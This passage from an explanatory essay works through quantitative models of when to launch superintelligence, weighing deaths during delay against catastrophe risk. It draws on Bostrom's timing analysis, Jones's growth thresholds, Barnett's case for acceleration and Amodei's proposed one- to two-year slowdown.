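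If such a foundation moved $1 billion from projects at GiveWell's bar to AI safety, it would forgo saving about 91,000 people, mostly poor children. It would instead save about 71,000 people across the world, about 7,000 of them among the poorest tenth. If the AI risk were 2% instead of 1%, the safety spending would save about 142,000 people, more than the GiveWell projects would, but only about 14,000 of them would be among the poorest tenth.

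## Counting what delay costs people alive today

Donors and taxpayers can fund AI safety, but a government or an AI company can also improve it by holding back a powerful system while researchers make it less dangerous. If that system would have cured diseases, some people who die during the delay would otherwise have lived. The reply from near-term risk is based on protecting people alive today, and that group includes those who would die during the delay, so the same concern can also support building AI faster.

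Spending on safety research reduces the payers' consumption, but it leads to deaths only if the money would otherwise have gone to something like malaria nets. Delaying AI can lead to deaths directly. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, out of a world population of some 8.2 billion. If a safe AI system would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay must lower the risk of universal death by roughly 0.76 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost by waiting. That is 400 times the reduction in risk that a $10 billion safety programme needed to achieve to pass the cautious government test for living Americans.

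### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk living people should accept for the sake of longer lives. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any person. He first compares launching it immediately with never launching it.

Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy when

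(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97.1%. If AI adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33.3%. Making life twice as good as well raises the two limits to 98.6% and 66.7%.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a patient who refuses the operation also dies of the disease in the end.

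At a 97% risk, launching immediately and never launching give the same number of expected years. Anyone who can wait for a safer launch should accept only a much lower risk. He also writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is also narrow in moral scope, since it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom says in a note at the head of the online version that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but dropped it to keep the text from growing further. He adds that anyone asking which timeline is best overall would have to consider other important factors.

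### A rule for when to stop waiting

In his next model, safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year until the launch, and people die at a fixed rate while they wait.

In a simplified version of the trade-off, let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone. Let m be the share of living people who die each year, and k the yearly rate at which safety research shrinks the risk. Suppose a successful launch gives everyone still alive such a long life that one more ordinary year beforehand hardly counts.

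Waiting a year raises the chance of success by about kp. But a fraction m of people die during that year, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of the long life. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

kp > m(1 − p)

so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = m/(k + m)

With m = 1/40 and k = 10%, the result is 20%. Bostrom's full formula gives 18.6% because it subtracts the small death rate after launch and compounds the yearly progress slightly differently.

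The rule no longer includes the length of the long life. A reader who finds 1,400 years arbitrary could use a million instead with little effect on the best launch date, because a longer life increases the loss from dying during the wait and the loss from a failed launch in the same proportion. The length does matter for the choice between launching now and never launching.

In the model, faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best delay before launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research removes 1% of it a year, launching at once is best, because waiting reduces the risk too little. At 10% a year the best delay is 9.4 years, but it falls to 3.9 years at 50% and 1.7 years at 90%, because the work is done sooner. Very long delays are best only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. At a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives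 about 31 years (the paper's table has 14.3, apparently a misprint). If the risk starts at 99% and never falls, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three features of people's preferences, one after another. The table gives the best delay when safety research removes 10% of the risk each year.

| Model | Risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | Risk at launch, if it started at 50% |
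|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 18.6% |
| Adding 3% pure time preference | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15.1% |
| Adding a life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 24.7% |
| Adding dislike of gambling with years of life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 20.6% |

Pure time preference, which gives later years less weight simply because they are later, favors a longer wait before launching advanced AI. Most of the benefits of a successful launch lie centuries away, while a failed launch would destroy the next few decades. Growth discounting, which gives future benefits less weight because people will be richer, doesn't apply here because the benefit is survival.

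The better life would be after launch, the shorter the wait that is worthwhile, since every year of delay is another year of ordinary life. But with these inputs, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above about 34%, because waiting would still improve the odds of reaching it.

Few people would toss a coin for double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death, and the last row accounts for this. For most people, ten more years are worth more when they expect to live for 30 years than when they expect to live for 1,390. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from studies of how people value different lengths of life. In these examples, this effect delays the best launch date by less than two years.

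In all four versions, a risk that starts at 50% falls to between 15% and 25% before launch. That is well below 97%, but higher than most forecasts of AI catastrophe described earlier. Someone who accepts the inputs and puts today's risk at 5% or less should therefore want no delay, unless safety research is very fast.

### A short pause once the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. Once it exists, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

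In his main scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then 25% a year for another year. Those rates cut the risk by 30% in under four months and by 48% in 1.3 years. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and finally to 2%.

The best pause usually ends when one of these phases does. If AGI were available today and progress in the third phase were 5% a year, the best choice at a risk of 1% would be to launch immediately. The best pause would be 3.6 months at a risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years, when the third phase ends, at 80% or more.

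These scenarios also give a reason to reach AGI sooner. Suppose it is ten years away by default, and safety research removes only 5% of the risk a year until then. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best course in the model is to build the system at once, if possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years before AGI would otherwise have become available. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on his model's assumption that the burst of progress would be just as large after a rushed decade as after a careful one.

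He also lets developers test the system during the pause. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a very dangerous system fails repeatedly, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years because systems that keep passing can launch early. Testing is only useful if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on a failed test.

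### Which death rate belongs in the rule

All these results depend on the death rate, and the paper's rate of 1/40 a year is too high for the years just ahead. It would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, or about 560,000 a day. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day is only 0.76% a year. With m = 0.76% and k = 10%, the simplified rule gives a launch risk of 7% instead of 20%.

He chose 1/40 because a constant yearly risk of death of that size gives people 40 more years on average. But the risk isn't constant, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and unlikely to die soon. Deaths in the group are few at first and rise as it ages. The rate of 0.76% can't last either, because it would give people an average of 132 more years. The world's overall death rate stays low partly because births keep the population young, but newborns don't join a group limited to people alive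 today.

The death rate does not rise with age in any of the paper's appendices. The basic model holds it at 1/40 until launch. A later model allows one abrupt change when AGI becomes available, to 1/20 if early AI makes the world more dangerous or to 1/1,400 if there is a medical breakthrough without superintelligence.

A rough correction is to start the death rate at 0.76% and let it grow by 3.7% a year, which still gives an average of about 40 years left. The simplified rule then uses whatever the death rate is at the time of launch. This calculation has no published source, but the formula above is enough to check it. With k = 10%, the results are:

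| Starting risk | Best delay, constant death rate of 1/40 | Best delay, death rate rising from 0.76% | Risk at launch, rising death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 5% |
| 10% | None | 2.6 years | 7.7% |
| 20% | None | 7.8 years | 9.2% |
| 50% | 9.2 years | 14.7 years | 11.5% |
| 80% | 13.9 years | 18.2 years | 12.9% |

If the starting risk is 20%, launching immediately gives the average living person an 80% chance of reaching the safe side. Waiting 7.8 years raises that to 85% with the rising death rate. With the constant rate of 1/40, the same wait would lower the chance to 75%, because so many people would die in the meantime.

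The correction also weakens the argument for rushing to AGI. In the example where AGI is ten years away by default, building it at once is still best under the simplified model if the starting risk is 20%. But at 50%, the best launch date moves from 1.3 years from now to about 9.4, which is so close to the default that there is little reason to rush.

Presentism counts only living people, a group that changes every year, so a government that followed it would keep changing its plan. Births would hold the group's death rate near 0.76%, so from a starting risk of 50% the government would wait almost 20 years, until the risk reached 7%. The people alive at the start would have preferred to stop waiting after 15 years.

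### How much risk growth alone would justify

The case for speed depends heavily on medicine, as Jones shows in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking if AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The limit is 4.9% with η = 2 and 1.9% with η = 3. Even infinite consumption would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because his formula puts a ceiling on well-being.

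If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the limits rise much higher, to 29.0% for η = 2 and 26.5% for η = 3. Most of the increase comes from giving future years more weight. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the death rate, so later years lose 2% of their weight annually without AI and 1.5% with it. A constant stream of well-being is then worth about 67 years of the present instead of 50. Someone who cares about that total would accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything to get the longer life, even with no growth.

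The ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life, which he describes as "in the same units" as extinction. If η is close to 1, growth alone justifies a 35% risk. A reader who doubts the medical benefits therefore needs a low η to defend moving quickly.

In another of his models, people choose how long to run an AI that adds 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction each year. With η = 2, they should stop after about four and a half years, having taken a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start. He also notes that poorer people have more to gain from higher consumption and so would accept bigger gambles.

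His limits apply to a choice between using AI and not using it. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and only then make calculations like these. A risk of 20% could therefore be below the limit he calculates with medical gains included and still be too high to take this year.

### The case for acceleration and the replies to it

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argues for faster AI development on behalf of people alive today. Advanced AI could give them longer, healthier and richer lives, and without it nearly all of them will die within decades. He thinks their interests should carry great weight and that speculation about what may happen in millions of years should not override them. If he is right, supporters of delay have to show both that AI is dangerous and that waiting reduces the danger enough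 to outweigh the harm to people who die during the wait.

Some evidence about what people care about supports him. Birth rates are falling in much of the world, and politics mostly concerns the living. But governments also plan to store nuclear waste for centuries, and a person can care more about her neighbours than about future people and still think it would be terrible if there were none.

The simplest model also implies trade-offs that most people would refuse. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read more generally as the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, someone who accepts a 97% chance that everyone dies for the sake of expected life-years should also accept a treatment that gives 3% of people 1,400 years each and kills everyone else. Hardly anyone would, even though the treatment leaves some survivors and a failed launch leaves none. A defender can answer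 that deliberately killing people is worse than allowing a dangerous technology, and that the acceptable risk is far lower in the later models. But even at the corrected threshold of 7%, the expected toll is about 570 million deaths.

People also care about more than how long they themselves live. Bostrom suggests that some grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake, while some younger people would hurry for their parents' sake, and concludes that these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true within families, but no opposing wish offsets the wish for humanity to continue.

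Even a weak wish to make human extinction less likely delays the launch by years, because waiting a few years past the best date for people alive today does them little harm. If the risk starts at 20% and the death rate rises from 0.76%, someone thinking only of living people would launch after 7.8 years, at a risk of 9.2%. If she would give up 2% of their chance of reaching the safe side to make extinction less likely, she would wait 13.4 years, and the risk would fall to 5.2%. If she would give up 10%, she would wait about 21 years and launch at a risk of 2.4%.

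The medical gains are also an assumption. Nobody has shown that superintelligence would stop ageing, or that everyone would get the treatment if it did. How much this doubt matters depends on what one counts. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a safe launch leads to 1,400-year lives, and otherwise people live as they do now. If life-years count, the long lives still account for most of the expected life-years after a safe launch, and delay is about 80% as bad relative to a catastrophe as it would be if long lives were certain. If every death counts the same, the harm from delay falls by 90%, because a safe launch would be expected to save only a tenth as many of the people who die while waiting.

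With a modest medical gain, the two counts are closer together. If AI adds 20 years to lives that would otherwise last another 40, the average person would lose 60 years in a catastrophe, and each person who dies during the delay would lose the extra 20. A year's delay then needs to remove only about a third as much risk to be worthwhile.

New treatments would also need trials and take years to reach everyone. Delaying the launch by a year would still delay the treatments by a year, but the people who missed them as a result would die in later years rather than during the delay itself.

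People alive today would lose much less by waiting for superintelligence if medicine advanced without it. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that other research would soon cut deaths from ageing by 90%, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, once the risk was minimal. He tests the effect of such a breakthrough but doesn't estimate how likely it is, so his main results leave out the chance that living people could live much longer by safer means.

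### Old and young, rich and poor

People of different ages have conflicting interests in when to launch, which an average launch date doesn't show. At k = 10%, a 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying each year would want to launch today only if the catastrophe risk were below 0.7%. Someone very old or ill, with a 10% chance of dying each year, would accept a risk of up to 50%. The 20-year-old's limit will rise as she ages, but for now she has good reason to let researchers continue. Young people also gain the most from safety spending, so they have more reason than older people to favor both spending and delay.

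Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. Old and sick people can't wait for a safer one, and people with hard lives have less to lose and more to gain. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people still have fewer years left on average because they die younger. His argument requires the benefits to reach the poor. If new treatments went to rich countries first, the poor would take the same risk of death for a smaller or later benefit.

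A different view of fairness favors a much later launch. Some people think that a life of about seventy years is complete and that more years add little. On this view, the old have almost nothing to gain from an early launch, while the young could lose the decades that matter most. Bostrom answers that extra years seem less valuable today because old age brings illness and loneliness, which the imagined medicine would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

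### An extra year or two

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development to gain "an extra year or two". For people alive today, the proposal is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than roughly

(share of people who die during the delay) × (1 − risk without the delay)

The table assumes that a safe launch would end nearly all ordinary deaths at once, which favours launching sooner. The first two columns of results use the death rate that starts at 0.76%, and the last uses the constant rate of 1/40.

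| Risk without the delay | Fall needed for one year | Fall needed for two years | Two years, death rate of 1/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 points (77% of the risk) | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5% | 0.7 points (15%) | 1.5 points (30%) | 4.9 points (97%) |
| 10% | 0.7 points (7%) | 1.4 points (14%) | 4.6 points (46%) |
| 20% | 0.6 points (3%) | 1.3 points (6%) | 4.1 points (21%) |
| 50% | 0.4 points (0.8%) | 0.8 points (1.6%) | 2.6 points (5%) |

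If the risk is 10%, Amodei's delay would have to remove between a fourteenth and a seventh of it to be worth it for people alive today. That seems plausible, but it depends on when the delay comes and how fast research reduces the risk at that stage, which nobody has measured. An early delay would remove too little if research removed only 5% of the risk a year. A delay that came once the dangerous system existed would remove nearly half the risk in 1.3 years if the burst of progress in Bostrom's scenarios is real, and that would easily be enough even at a starting risk of 5%.

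If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, a one-year delay would have to remove three quarters of that risk to be worthwhile, and no two-year delay could be. Someone who accepts that estimate and expects AI to cure ageing can consistently oppose any delay but support spending $10 billion on safety research, which needs to remove only 0.19% of the risk. If they expect no medical breakthrough, they could support both, because delay would mainly mean losing some years of faster growth.

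Any harm from the delay itself must be subtracted from the fall in risk. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, work could move to less careful countries or into military programmes, and computing power could build up and cause a sudden leap in AI capabilities when the pause ends. The leading developer could pause alone with fewer of these dangers, but Bostrom puts its lead at a few months at most, so a delay of a year or two would need an agreement between rivals or action by governments.

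A temporary pause could also last much longer than planned, or become permanent. If a two-year pause had a one-in-ten chance of lasting twenty years, the expected number of people who died while waiting would nearly double.

More safety funding can reduce the need to delay superintelligence if it speeds up research. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at launch starts at 50%, the annual death rate rises from 0.76%, and the launch comes at the best time. If research removes 5% of the risk a year, the wait is almost 17 years, and the average person alive today has a 66% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. If extra funding doubled the rate to 10%, that chance would rise to 76% and the wait would be two years shorter. People who want superintelligence soon for the sake of those alive today therefore have a reason to fund safety research.
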